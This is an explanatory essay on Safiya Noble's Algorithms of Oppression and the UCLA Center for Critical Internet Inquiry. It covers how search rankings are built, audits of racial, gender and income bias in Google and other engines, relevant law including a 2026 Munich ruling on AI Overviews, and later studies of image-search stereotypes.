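# Algorithms of Oppression and the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry's work on algorithmic discrimination

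## The book, the center and the basic ideas

*Algorithms of Oppression: How Search Engines Reinforce Racism* is a book that Safiya Umoja Noble, now a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published in 2018. Noble argues that commercial search engines, especially Google, reproduce racism and sexism, and that their owners are responsible for the results. In 2019, she and Sarah T. Roberts, another UCLA internet scholar, founded the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry (C2i2), which works on the harm that internet technologies do to vulnerable groups. Both the book and the center are part of a wider debate about algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats a social group worse or produces worse outcomes for it.

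### From a search to a book

The book grew out of a Google search for "black girls". A friend suggested the search to Noble in 2009, and she took the results for an aberration. In the spring of 2011, when Noble was a doctoral student in Illinois, her preteen stepdaughter and cousins of about the same age were visiting for the weekend, and she looked online for things that might interest them. She ran the search before letting the girls near the screen, and the first page of results was full of pornography. Noble (2018) recalls in *A Society, Searching*, the book's first chapter, that she had expected her search history and the many Black feminist texts on her laptop to have shifted the results, but they had not.

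Noble gives more than one date for this episode in the book, but the results page she reprints is from September 18, 2011. Her query contained neither "porn" nor "sex". She wrote in Time that the text of the first page used a vulgar term for female genitals four times as a noun for Black girls, "sugary" twice and "porn star" once. She still suspected a fluke, she told Digital Trends, and over the next year she searched for the names of other groups, such as Asian girls and Latinas, and often got pornography for those too. By August 2012 Google had changed its algorithm and pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", though Noble still found it for Latinas and Asian women. She wrote that her chapter covers commercial search between 2009 and 2015 and would be historical by the time anyone read it.

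Noble developed the searches into a dissertation in library and information science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, which she finished in December 2012. *Searching for black girls* (Noble, 2012) combined content analysis, which sorts and counts what appears on a page, with critical discourse analysis, which examines language and images for the social relations behind them. She concluded that the first page of Google's results favored harmful representations of Black women and girls that were familiar from older mass media. In spring 2012, before finishing the dissertation, she published a magazine article that she described as the version of her research for the general public, and invited readers to run the searches themselves (Noble, 2012). In a journal article the following year, *Google Search*, Noble asked what results Google returns about Black girls and what those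 results mean in their historical and social setting. The book keeps both questions and adds image searches, autocomplete suggestions, library catalogs and a case for regulation.

Noble's advertising career and her training in library science help explain her approach. By her own account, she spent twelve years in marketing and advertising before she became a professor, selling products to African American and Latino customers and protecting corporate clients from looking racist. She therefore knew the advertising trade when she began studying Google, and she asked who profits from a results page. In library science, librarians have long argued over classification and have documented how the Library of Congress Subject Headings and the Dewey Decimal System misrepresented women, Black people, Jewish people and the Roma, among others. Someone with that background is likely to see a ranked list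 as a kind of catalog, which people designed and can redesign.

### The Center for Critical Internet Inquiry

UCLA (2021) dates C2i2's founding to 2019, after *Algorithms of Oppression* was published, so the research behind the book is Noble's own rather than the center's.

In November 2019, the center's founders, Roberts and Noble (2019), listed its areas of research as content moderation, racial and gender harassment, consumer protection on digital platforms, the effects of those platforms on vulnerable people, and "always-on" devices. They promised original empirical work as well as critical analysis for policymakers and the public. They also adopted the book's term "technological redlining". Redlining was the practice of refusing loans or charging more for them in neighborhoods where Black people lived, and the newer term covers digital systems with similar effects. Roberts and Noble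 rejected "ostensibly value-free studies of technology" and wrote that their work "dismantles notions of neutrality in digital systems". The center's research therefore treats the non-neutrality of technology more as a premise than as a hypothesis to test.

Roberts mainly studies commercial content moderation, the work of people who check what users post on websites against the law and the site's rules. This research is separate from Noble's work on search.

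The first grant on record to the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry (C2i2) was $125,000 from the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism and research on democracy. It supported research on content moderation, discrimination and the governance of the commercial internet from the perspective of marginalized groups. The grant was part of more than $3.5 million for internet policy research that the foundation announced on November 3, 2019, and divided among 22 recipients (Knight Foundation, 2019). In August 2020, according to the center, the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, chose it as one of several members of an international network and awarded it $2.9 million to start a Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power, led by Noble and Roberts. Noble told MyNewsLA that the time had come to consider "abolitionist and restorative interventions" against the social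 harms of internet technologies.

The Archewell Foundation, the charity of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, has also supported the center, though nobody has published an amount. UCLA announced a gift in January 2021, and the foundation's *Investing in a Better World Online* confirms the partnership and mentions a further grant, partly for a new initiative on digital civil rights. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry* (2021) records $400,000 for the two years from October 2021. The Luce Foundation paid for graduate fellowships to build up critical internet studies as a field. Minderoo's grant makes up about 85 percent of the total from the three grants with published amounts. Noble's $625,000 MacArthur Fellowship of 2021 went to her personally rather than to the center.

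UCLA Gender Studies' *Current Projects* lists four C2i2 initiatives: the Minderoo initiative, a Critical Internet Studies Program, Digital Civil Rights, and a Data, Power, and Racial Justice Initiative. The UCLA School of Education & Information Studies' news posts about the center from 2020 and 2021 cover grants, an artist residency, a yearlong series of events on Black women and technology, and the founders' appointments and public appearances, but no study of search engines. A brief search for empirical work on search or ranking under C2i2's own name also found none. Such work may exist, but the evidence about search engines in this debate comes from Noble's book and from researchers elsewhere.

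By July 2026 the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry (C2i2) had little public presence. Its home page held one sentence, about a community of scholars who study the "past, present and future of the Internet", and an email address. UCLA Gender Studies' page *Sarah T. Roberts* still lists Roberts as the center's faculty director. Noble's connection is less clear. Her UCLA faculty profile, *Safiya U. Noble*, lists her as co-director of the center from 2019 to 2021, but both the profile and her own website describe her as co-directing the Minderoo initiative there.

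Since 2022 Noble has directed another UCLA center. Her faculty profile and a biography from the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry call it the Center on Race & Digital Justice. *About*, the biography on her website, calls it the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, as does *UCLA Awarded $300,000 State Grant to Launch Public Interest Technology Pathways* (2026), a UCLA DataX press release of June 26, 2026. Noble appears as founder and director under both names, so this is almost certainly one center that changed its name, but no announcement of the change or stated reason for it has turned up. The center's stated focus is accountability and repair for the harms of digital technology and AI. It shares the state grant with DataX, UCLA's campus-wide hub for data research. The grant pays for a new undergraduate minor, transfer routes from community colleges and a certificate for working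 adults.

### How a search engine orders its results

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. A program called a crawler downloads pages whose addresses it already has, follows the links on them to other pages, and repeats the process across the web. The engine then builds an index that lists the pages where each word occurs, like the index at the back of a book. When somebody searches for "black girls", the engine can look up both words and find the pages on both lists.

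That may leave millions of pages, and few people look past the first ten or twenty. Which pages people see therefore depends almost entirely on the last step, ranking, which orders the results by the system's estimate of how well each answers the query. The estimate uses many signals, including where the query words appear on a page, how recent the page is, where the searcher is, and what earlier searchers clicked on.

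Links are another signal, and Google's founders built their first ranking method, PageRank, on them. They treated a link as a vote, and gave more weight to votes from pages that had themselves collected many. In its usual form the score of a page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/L(*q*)

Here *N* is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, L(*q*) is the number of outgoing links on *q*, and *d* is a constant, typically 0.85. With that value, a page with a score of 0.03 and three outgoing links passes 0.85 × 0.01, or 0.0085, to each page it links to. Because every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with guessed scores and repeats the calculation until they settle. A page's final score is the share of time a reader would spend there if they mostly clicked links at random and occasionally jumped to a random page.

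This formula measures how much attention a page gets from people who make links, not whether the page is accurate or whether the people it describes would recognize themselves in it. Site owners can also try to improve their own rankings, a practice called search engine optimization. A company with hundreds of interlinked sites and staff to tune them has a large advantage over a girls' club with a single page. Google's present system combines later versions of PageRank with many other signals and machine-learned models, and the company keeps the exact method secret.

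Google selects advertisements separately from unpaid results. Advertisers bid to appear beside particular queries, and each search triggers an automatic auction that weighs the size of the bid and the predicted usefulness of the ad. The advertiser typically pays when someone clicks. A shoe shop that bids on "running shoes" can appear at the top of the page until its budget runs out. A magazine's shoe review further down holds its place through ranking alone, and the magazine pays Google nothing. Google labels the ads, but Noble cites surveys by the Pew Research Center's internet project in which most people could not tell paid advertising from "genuine" results.

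### Audits, and two legal ideas of discrimination

Outsiders cannot read the algorithm, so they test how the system behaves. In an algorithm audit, researchers choose a set of inputs, feed them to the system and compare the outputs. Their queries might differ only in one respect, such as the race that a name suggests, while they keep the searcher's location, account and time of day as constant as they can.

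In a small, well-known audit, a Harvard researcher searched Google for people's names. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?* reported that names more common among African Americans brought up significantly more advertisements for criminal record searches. In a much larger audit, Stanford researchers spent six months collecting the first page of Google results for every candidate for federal office in the 2018 US elections, about 4 million web addresses. They found no political bias, only a preference for authoritative sources, according to Stanford News (2019). The two findings are compatible because the first concerns race in advertising and the second concerns party politics in search results for candidates.

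An audit can establish a pattern but is much weaker evidence of its cause. The criminal-record ads could have resulted from the advertisers' choice of wording, from users who clicked on some ads more than others and so trained the system to show them, or from the design of Google's auction. Noble interprets what she calls "only a handful of illustrative searches" against the history of race and gender in the United States, so her own study is not an audit in this statistical sense. Her screenshots prove that Google returned those results on those days, but they can't establish how often such results appear across the many queries people might type. Estimating that requires the larger measurements that others made later.

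US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. *Algorithmic Bias Explained*, a guide from the Greenlining Institute, a California advocacy group, illustrates both with hiring software. Disparate treatment means acting on a discriminatory motive or basing a decision on a protected trait such as race or gender, as when software rejects women because they are women. Disparate impact means applying a rule that is neutral on its face but burdens one group disproportionately and without adequate justification. For example, software that rejects everyone under six feet tall does not use gender, but it rejects far more women than men, and the employer may be liable unless the job requires that height.

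The 2011 results page does not fit either idea well. The person searching supplied the race and gender, and Google was not deciding on anyone's application. According to the Greenlining Institute, no general US law prohibits algorithmic bias as such, and existing discrimination laws cover particular fields such as credit, education, housing and employment. Search results that degrade a group usually fall outside these laws. The institute's guide does count reinforced stereotypes and injuries to dignity among the harms of AI, along with lost jobs and more expensive credit. Most of the harm Noble documented in her searches was stereotyping or injury to dignity.

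## Algorithmic oppression: the argument about search engines

Noble coined the term "algorithmic oppression" for the harm that people of color, women and other marginalized groups suffer because of how companies build, own and fund information systems. In the book's introduction, she calls it "fundamental to the operating system of the web". She dislikes the word "glitch" because it suggests a nearly perfect system that went wrong once.

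Algorithmic oppression can occur without a software error, skewed training data or intentional discrimination. A software error makes a program do something its makers did not intend, and correcting the code ends the problem. Skewed training data leaves out or mislabels a group, and better examples may fix the fault. Intentional discrimination requires a person who means to treat a group worse. But a ranking system can run exactly as designed, on complete data, at a company where nobody wishes Black girls harm, and still put pornography first because it attracts clicks and advertisers. In Social Science Space's 2024 interview *Safiya Noble on Search Engines*, Noble said she was not interested in whether programmers meant harm, since outcomes are a better starting point for solving the problem.

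In 2015 Google's photo software tagged Black people as "apes". Google treated the tags as a mistake to fix quickly, while Noble counts them as evidence that racism is part of how the web works. They could be both. But if Noble counts every such mistake as evidence, she needs more than a list of mistakes to show that racism is part of how the web works.

She does not number her steps, but her argument comes down to four claims:

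1. People treat search results as neutral and credible.
2. Ranking reflects commercial interests and design choices.
3. Those choices degrade some groups or misinform people about them.
4. The company could choose otherwise and is therefore responsible.

### Trust and money

The evidence that people trust search engines is good. In the Pew surveys that Noble cites, 73 percent of users said most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy. She also cites a 2013 study in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson manipulated the order of search results about political candidates. This shifted voters' preferences, and 75 percent of participants did not notice the manipulation.

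These findings concern trust in general. Someone who relies on Google to find a restaurant won't necessarily conclude from a page of pornography that Black girls are sexual objects. To connect trust with such beliefs, Noble told Social Science Space that research on mass media found that people exposed to racist and sexist stereotypes become less sensitive to the groups concerned. Applying this finding about older media to search is plausible but needs its own test.

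To show how money influences search engines, Noble cites Google's founders, who wrote as graduate students that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". She also cites a 2010 report by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which found that Google placed its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, above competing ones.

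Noble's claim that Google's advertising system also influences the results that do not look like advertising is weaker. Google selects ads in a separate auction, and the fact that it favors its own services does not show that buying an ad raises a customer's unpaid listing. She wrote in Time that the top result for "black girls" was unpaid and the paid results were in a sidebar. Google did profit from this kind of sidebar, since it did not block explicit content from its ad system until 2014. But her argument depends only on Google deciding which signals count and on wealthy site owners being able to pay specialists to exploit them, and neither is in serious dispute.

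### What the cases show

The publisher's description of *Algorithms of Oppression* contrasts a search for "black girls" with one for "white girls". The first search shows that two words with no sexual meaning could bring up pornography. Noble wrote in Time that her 2013 results for white girls, among others, also sexualized girls, commercialized them or presented them as curiosities, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Comparing the two searches also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from Google's design and how much from pornographers' use of "black girls" as a label on the web.

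In June 2016, Kabir Ali, a teenager in Virginia, made a sharper comparison by changing one word in a Google Images search. He filmed himself searching for "three black teenagers", which returned mug shots, and then for "three white teenagers", which returned wholesome pictures. But the difference might have come as much from the captions that news sites and photo agencies attach to their pictures as from Google's ranking.

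The most serious case is Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who murdered nine Black worshipers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. In his manifesto, he wrote that the killing of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager, had prompted him to google "black on White crime", and that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Noble (2017) objected that his results did not lead him to FBI statistics, which show that white Americans commit most of the violence against white Americans. When she searched for "black on white crimes" for the book, she also found sources that distorted the subject.

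In KPBS's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google For Information About Race?* (2017), reporters repeated Roof's search in December 2016 and January 2017. The Council's site was not among the top results, but several white supremacist sites were, including one in second place. When the reporters typed only "black on", Google's first suggestion was "black on white crime".

It is therefore fairly clear that Google ranked racist propaganda highly for this query. It is less clear that the propaganda made Roof a murderer. His own account is the only evidence of what he saw, since no public archive preserves old rankings. His lawyer told the jury that "every bit of motivation" came from the internet, but a defense lawyer had reason to argue this. Roof may also have been looking for what he found. Noble wrote that the results bolstered an "already racist outlook", and according to Pacific Standard's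 *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search* she does not assume that better results would have prevented the massacre. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks hate groups, went further. Its *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018) attributed his immersion in propaganda "at least in part" to what Google's algorithm can do to "fragile minds". The evidence supports Noble's account better than the SPLC's.

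In the book's conclusion, Noble discusses Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses. She interviewed Kandis, who owns a Black hair salon in a college town and was losing business. Noble attributes the loss to Yelp's methods, which made the salon hard to find, and to the local university's retreat from affirmative action, which presumably left fewer Black students in town. The interview shows how a ranking can affect someone's livelihood as well as her dignity. A single interview cannot separate Yelp's effect from the university's, or establish that Yelp treats Black owners worse than other owners.

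Noble describes a two-year effort to have the Library of Congress replace the subject heading "illegal aliens" with a term such as "noncitizens". Catalogers chose the old heading, and no advertisers were involved. This supports her view that classification involves judgments about people, but it also suggests that advertising is not the only cause of bad judgments.

### Control and responsibility

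Noble wrote in Time that Google usually responds to such cases by denying responsibility and then fixing the results. "If Google isn't responsible for its algorithm, then who is?" she asked a reporter. After Ali's video spread, one of his followers noticed that the search results for white teenagers now included a criminal-looking one.

Searches for "Jew" had raised the same question years before. When Jewish groups complained that the results included antisemitic and Holocaust-denying sites, Google explained that its algorithm had produced them automatically, and advised people to search for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead. Noble still found a mixture of antisemitic and informative sites in 2012. Yet Google could evidently intervene when it had to. Two Harvard researchers had concluded in 2002 that it was removing neo-Nazi sites from its results where local law required it, as in France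 and Germany.

Being able to prevent a harm does not by itself make a company responsible for it. No company can foresee every bad results page its system will assemble, and the case for blame is stronger once someone has complained. Google's conduct over "Jew" is therefore easier to criticize than the "black girls" results were before anyone had reported them. Noble holds companies to a stricter standard. She told Social Science Space that technology companies should answer for propaganda just as an oil company has to clean up its spill. But an oil company owns the oil it spills, whereas Google lists pages that other people wrote. The central disagreement about her fourth claim is probably how much that difference matters.

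### The mirror objection

In October 2013 an advertising agency made posters for the United Nations from real Google suggestions, which completed "women should" with "stay at home" and "be slaves". The posters presented the suggestions as a measure of public opinion. Noble thought the campaign important but objected that it blamed the people who search and left out Google. Google describes search much as the campaign did. A spokesperson told the reporters in the KPBS story that search is "a reflection of the content and information" on the internet.

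Suppose 1,000 people type the same query, and 900 want pornography while 100 want pages for or about girls. An engine that ranks by clicks may fill all ten places on the first page with pornography. That page is relevant in the ordinary sense of the word, because nine in ten searchers get what they wanted, and the engine did not create their wishes.

The other 100 get nothing they can use and are harmed by the page, and some of them may be children. If the page changed, the 900 could add the word "porn" in a second, while the 100 now have no equally obvious word to add, although they can turn on a filter. Even ranking by popularity doesn't require all ten links to be pornographic. If one suitable link is enough to satisfy a person, nine pornographic links and one link to a girls' club satisfy all 1,000 people, while ten pornographic links satisfy only 900.

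Clicks are also a poor record of what people want, because ranking affects what they click. Epstein told the reporters that the top two results draw half of all clicks. And if 50 of the 100 disappointed searchers stop using the query, 900 of the remaining 950 want pornography, so the majority grows from 90 to about 95 percent without anyone changing their mind.

Noble's main reply is to ask how people in a minority could ever influence the way a search engine represents them if the majority rules in search results. She adds that advertising and search engine optimization distort popularity, and that what is most popular is not necessarily most true. Her point about minorities would hold even if search results reflected popularity perfectly, but her point about distortion depends on how far money affected a particular page, which she could not measure.

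The mirror objection is still partly right, since users supplied the demand and website owners supplied the pages, and Noble accepts that users help to shape results. *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, a philosophy paper that takes up her cases, considers design and user behavior together. It does so using the idea of "white ignorance" from the philosopher Charles Mills, who held that societies can systematically produce and protect false beliefs about race. This seems better than blaming only the company or only the public.

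### A few searches, since changed

Noble told Social Science Space that she had run "dozens and dozens of searches" combining the US census's racial and ethnic categories with gender, but the book discusses a handful. She defends close reading because it can explain the conditions behind a result in a way that numbers cannot. One page of pornographic results is enough to disprove the belief that Google's results are always neutral. But the subtitle's claim that search engines "reinforce racism" is general and needs support from larger audits, especially since Noble selected some of the searches in the book herself and others spread online because they were shocking.

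The "black girls" results had also changed more than five years before the book came out, which Noble takes as further proof that Google could act. This reasoning risks counting any result as confirmation, since bad results would prove oppression and better ones would prove Google's control. But her view does make a prediction. If Google fixes individual queries after bad publicity and leaves the system alone, similar queries that nobody has publicized should still return bad results. Her 2012 searches for Latinas and Asian women fit that prediction, though there were few of them. Noble has become more confident about her own influence. In the book she could not say that her 2012 magazine article had affected Google, but in the 2024 interview she credited herself and other critics with the improvement.

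The change in results led to a public quarrel in February 2018, shortly before the book's publication. Alexander Magoun was an outreach historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional body for technology. On its official Twitter account, he pointed out that a search suggested in the book's promotional text did not produce the promised results. Some scholars found his comments dismissive or inappropriate, according to History News Network's *Was This Technology historian plagiarized?*. Magoun apologized for "unprofessional & disrespectful remarks" about a book "which I have not read". The columnist Ferguson, in *In Search of Black and White*, defended the original tweet as a fact check of an "arguable" piece of evidence. Ferguson has a point about the promotional text, since inviting readers to run a search in 2018 implies that it will still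 produce the promised results, but Magoun's search had no bearing on screenshots from 2011.

### Reviews and honors

Most reviews were favorable, and several did little to test the argument. Christian (2019), in the International Journal of Communication, wrote that the book completely nullified the claim that technology is neutral. Burns (2019), in *Book Review Symposium*, began by assuming that readers of a leftist journal would probably share his enthusiasm. *Ideologies of Boring Things*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, adds more by treating search as infrastructure, like a road that favors some neighborhoods by its route and that people stop noticing once they are used to it.

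Existing criticism of the book is narrow. The Financial Times disagreed with one of Noble's remedies, and a favorable personal review on Kara.Reviews criticized her for repeatedly re-explaining the "black girls" example. No sustained scholarly rebuttal has turned up. The absence may reflect who chooses to review such books as much as the strength of the argument.

Leiden University's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2026) announced that Noble would receive an honorary doctorate on February 9, 2026, for her contributions to science, education and society. The honor is good evidence of her standing, but it is no evidence for or against her claims about Google.

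### Remedies

Noble wants people who know a subject to select and organize information about it, as librarians do. She told Social Science Space that there should be more search engines with distinct purposes, including ad-free ones run by librarians, scholars and teachers. Google would remain useful for shopping. She also sketched her own design, the "Imagine Engine". DataIQ's *Algorithms of Oppression* describes a design that replaces the ranked list with something like a color wheel, arranges results by whether they are commercial, noncommercial, entertainment or sexual, and lets the user block racist or pornographic ones.

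Her library case complicates this remedy, because trained people also chose the term "illegal aliens". Roberts's research on content moderation, which Noble quotes in the book, complicates it too. A moderator told Roberts that his company's internal rules did not treat blackface as hate speech by default, and that his repeated objections never changed the policy. When people make the selections, it is possible to ask who decided and why, but their decisions are not necessarily fairer.

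Noble also wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications, to limit racist and otherwise prejudiced material online. She wants the government to break up and regulate Google and similar monopolies because she thinks their size makes real competition largely impossible.

Noble doubts that hiring would be enough, because a new engineer doesn't change a company's owners, customers or source of revenue. She does think technology companies overlook some problems because they have few Black and Latino employees, and in Time she urged them to train engineers in the history of marginalized people and to employ graduates in fields such as African American studies. She also objects to blaming a "pipeline" problem, meaning a shortage of qualified candidates, because that explanation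 leaves out racism and sexism in the industry. The Financial Times reviewer suspected that more diverse leadership would achieve more than hiring humanities graduates, since Black executives would be more likely to defend the interests of Black people when these conflicted with profit. This partly answers Noble's objection, because executives have more power than engineers to change the business, though they too have shareholders.

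### Free speech and the Munich ruling

The First Amendment is an obstacle to regulating search rankings in the United States. In Zhang v. Baidu (2014), democracy activists sued Baidu, a Chinese search engine, alleging that it had kept their writing out of its results in the United States. A federal court in New York dismissed the suit and compared the company's choices to those of a newspaper editor. KPBS reports that American courts have repeatedly rejected such challenges, including one over results that allegedly favored Google's own companies and paid advertisers.

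The free speech objection is strongest against Noble's proposal that agencies restrict prejudiced content, since the First Amendment protects even hate speech, as she acknowledges. It is weaker against antitrust action, which need not dictate what a company ranks first. It also conflicts with the mirror defense, because a company that claims an editor's freedom to select can hardly say that its results merely reflect the web. The free speech argument therefore protects Google in court, but by making it, Google concedes much of Noble's claim that ranking involves choices.

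A German court has since held Google directly liable for text that its software writes. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued an interim injunction over an AI Overview, the machine-written answer shown above Google's search results. The overview had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), two Munich publishers had complained, and the court reasoned that an AI Overview is Google's own new content, unlike a list of links with quotations from the sources. Google replied that people can "dig deeper and verify".

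German courts had previously excused search engines partly because they cannot investigate what strangers write. In this case, the court found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but failed to do so even after the publishers had complained by letter, email and online form, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The ruling was not final when the German news agency dpa reported it, and Google could still appeal, according to Newswav's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case*.

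The case concerned false claims about publishers, not discrimination, and the court's distinction excludes ordinary result lists like the one Noble saw in 2011. An AI Overview that repeated a stereotype about Black girls would be Google's own content by the same reasoning. But a stereotype about millions of people may not give any one person a claim like that of the publishers, who could point to a false statement about themselves.

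## What later studies of search engines and AI answers found

Journalists and academics outside C2i2 carried out all the studies below, only some of which build on Noble's work. Her cases don't show whether results differ between groups across many searches, whether the search engine contributes to the difference or only reproduces what is on the web, or whether seeing such results changes what people believe.

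### Differences between groups

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, reports that five of the top ten results for "black girls" in Noble's original study were sexual or pornographic and three were blogs about Black women's and girls' social or cultural lives. No systematic rerun of her queries has turned up. But when The Markup (2020), a nonprofit newsroom, checked "Black girls" in July 2020, Google's ordinary results led to nonprofit groups such as Black Girls Code.

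Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to bid on, still linked "Black girls" with pornography. It offered 435 terms for the phrase, and Google's own filter marked 203 of them, or 47 percent, as "adult ideas", according to The Independent's *Google made pornographic suggestions for ads targeted at women of colour*. Replacing "girls" with "boys" produced the same terms. The tool suggested nothing for "white girls" or "white boys", according to The Root's *Google's Online Marketing Tool Identified 'Black Girls' Searches With Porn*. Google said that its filters had not worked as intended, and it blocked suggestions for every combination of a racial or ethnic term with "girls" or "boys".

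It is odd that the tool returned nothing for white children, since the web has plenty of pornography labeled "white girls". A filter probably already blocked that phrase but missed the others. If so, the racial difference came from uneven filtering as well as from the web's content. The episode also fits Noble's prediction that Google fixes what attracts bad publicity and leaves related parts of the system alone. However, the tool is for advertisers, and children looking for things to do would never have seen it.

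The closest thing to a systematic follow-up of Noble's searches is Urman and Makhortykh's (2022) audit of how Google's unpaid and sponsored text results sexualize different national and gender groups. Their paper, *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, reports evidence that the results sexualize women, particularly women from the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This makes it hard to dismiss Noble's findings for Latinas and Asian women as the result of a few unlucky queries.

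Researchers have also tested Google's search by image, which takes a picture and returns a label for it. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, submitted more than 40,000 faces of different ages and races. White men received more varied and more positive labels, while the labels for women and nonwhite people were often stereotyped. The researchers attribute this to the training data and to the attitudes of Google's designers and owners, using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of how elites reproduce their culture. They did not measure anyone's attitudes, so that part of the explanation is an inference.

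A much larger study concerns income. Lincoln Quillian and Carson Phillips, sociologists at Northwestern University, had software search Google for college-related terms as if from nearly every US zip code with more than 100 residents, over eight weeks in December 2023 and January 2024. Quillian's abstract for a talk on the study, *Digital Redlining in College Recruitment*, gives a sample of 59,937, which probably counts searches, since the country has fewer zip codes than that. The researchers graded the colleges that appeared in the results by completion rates, loan defaults, graduates' earnings and social mobility.

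Searches from poorer zip codes returned worse colleges on average. Colleges with poor outcomes made up about 30 percent of results in zip codes with a household income of $50,000 and less than 10 percent in those above $150,000, according to Washington Monthly. Searchers in affluent areas were up to three times as likely to see the colleges with the best outcomes. The researchers repeated the test in 2025 with Google's AI summaries and found similar results.

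Google told the magazine that it shows locally relevant results but does not "personalize results in this way based on inferred income levels". This may well be true, but an engine that favors nearby colleges can still give poor neighborhoods worse results, without estimating income, if the colleges near them are worse. Quillian names the quality of nearby colleges as a key driver of inequality in the unpaid results. For the sponsored results, he found evidence that for-profit and online colleges target low-income zip codes, a practice Google's denial does not cover because it concerns only Google's own systems.

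The researchers told Washington Monthly that geography explains 40 to 80 percent of the patterns, and that click rates, personal data and paid targeting also contribute. The claim about personal data is the least certain, because simulated searches from a zip code cannot show how Google treats an individual student.

Differences by income also can't be treated as differences by race. Rural areas fared worse than dense urban ones, so some of the disadvantaged places are poor, white and rural. The evidence on race in college recruitment comes from a different company, Meta. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California found in 2024 that Meta's algorithm was more likely to show Black users ads for "predatory" for-profit colleges, the same magazine reports. Those ads appeared on a social network without users searching for them.

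### Different engines, the same web

Google also defended its results as a mirror of the web when Kabir Ali's video spread in 2016. It told the Huffington Post UK that "unpleasant portrayals of sensitive subject matter online" can affect image results, according to *Fairness in Image Search* (2023). Researchers can test this defense by running the same queries on several search engines at once. If the engines merely mirror the web, they should return similar pages.

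Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, studied search results for queries about lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, intersex and queer people. Between April and June 2024, they collected more than 1.5 million results in eight European countries from Google, Bing, Russia's Yandex and Mojeek, a small British search engine. They analyzed the 561,317 results from Britain, France and Germany, which were returned for 1,297 queries. About half of the queries were neutral, such as "gay rights", and the rest were negative, such as "gay agenda". To judge the results, the researchers used credibility scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates websites from 0 to 100 and considers those below 60 untrustworthy.

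| Engine | Untrustworthy sites per first page | Results from sites flagged for disinformation, neutral queries on topics | The same, negative queries on topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 0.1 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| Google | 0.3 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Yandex | 1.9 | 2% | 14% |
| Mojeek | 2.9 | 3% | 9% |

Rönnback and colleagues found that the choice of search engine affected how often potentially polarizing results appeared more than the country, language or wording of the query did. They counted a result as potentially polarizing if its source was both untrustworthy and politically slanted. About 3% of Google results met that definition, compared with 26% of Mojeek results.

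This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the mirror defense. Four engines searched the same web for the same words and returned very different pages, so what a searcher sees depends heavily on how a company builds its engine. The comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking, because each engine also keeps its own index and may lack pages that another has. However, companies also choose which pages to collect.

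The numbers give less support to Noble's case against Google in particular. On this subject, Google kept most of the untrustworthy material off its first page, even when the query was hostile. The worst results came from Mojeek, which collects no information about its users and deliberately favors lesser-known and less authoritative sources. Its results suggest that competition alone would not protect minorities from hostile material, though the alternative Noble has in mind would, unlike Mojeek, be run by librarians and scholars.

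NewsGuard's credibility scores apply to whole sites rather than pages, so a degrading page on a reputable site can still score well, and an obscure site with no rating may publish decent pages. The study by Rönnback and colleagues left out platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, and it did not measure pornography, the main problem in Noble's searches. The researchers think they probably underestimated polarizing content because NewsGuard covers few obscure sites, and they call their explanation of why the engines differ speculative.

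### What exposure does to people

The engine comparison counted what people could see but did not test whether it changed their minds. The best evidence on that question comes from experiments on gender that used pictures.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the languages of dozens of countries. The results showed more men in countries where men and women were less equal, roughly as the mirror defense predicts. The researchers then showed volunteers pictures of people in little-known occupations, with the proportions of men and women typical of either more equal or less equal countries. Volunteers who saw mostly men were more likely to imagine a man in the job and to choose a man for it. Search results that accurately reflect inequality may therefore help preserve it.

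*Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared more than a million pictures from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, covering 3,495 social categories such as "nurse" and "banker", with text from the same sources. Gender stereotypes were stronger in the pictures than in the text, and women were scarcer in the pictures than in census data. In an experiment, people who googled images of occupations came away with more gender-biased beliefs than people who googled written descriptions. The study did not compare Google's ranking with a fairer one, so it does not show how much of the effect is due to ranking.

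A follow-up, *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (2025), examined age as well as gender. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but nearly 1.4 million online images and videos portrayed women as younger than men, most of all in high-status and well-paid occupations. Nine language models contained the same association between women and youth. In an experiment with 459 people, googling pictures of occupations strengthened this association in their beliefs and hiring preferences.

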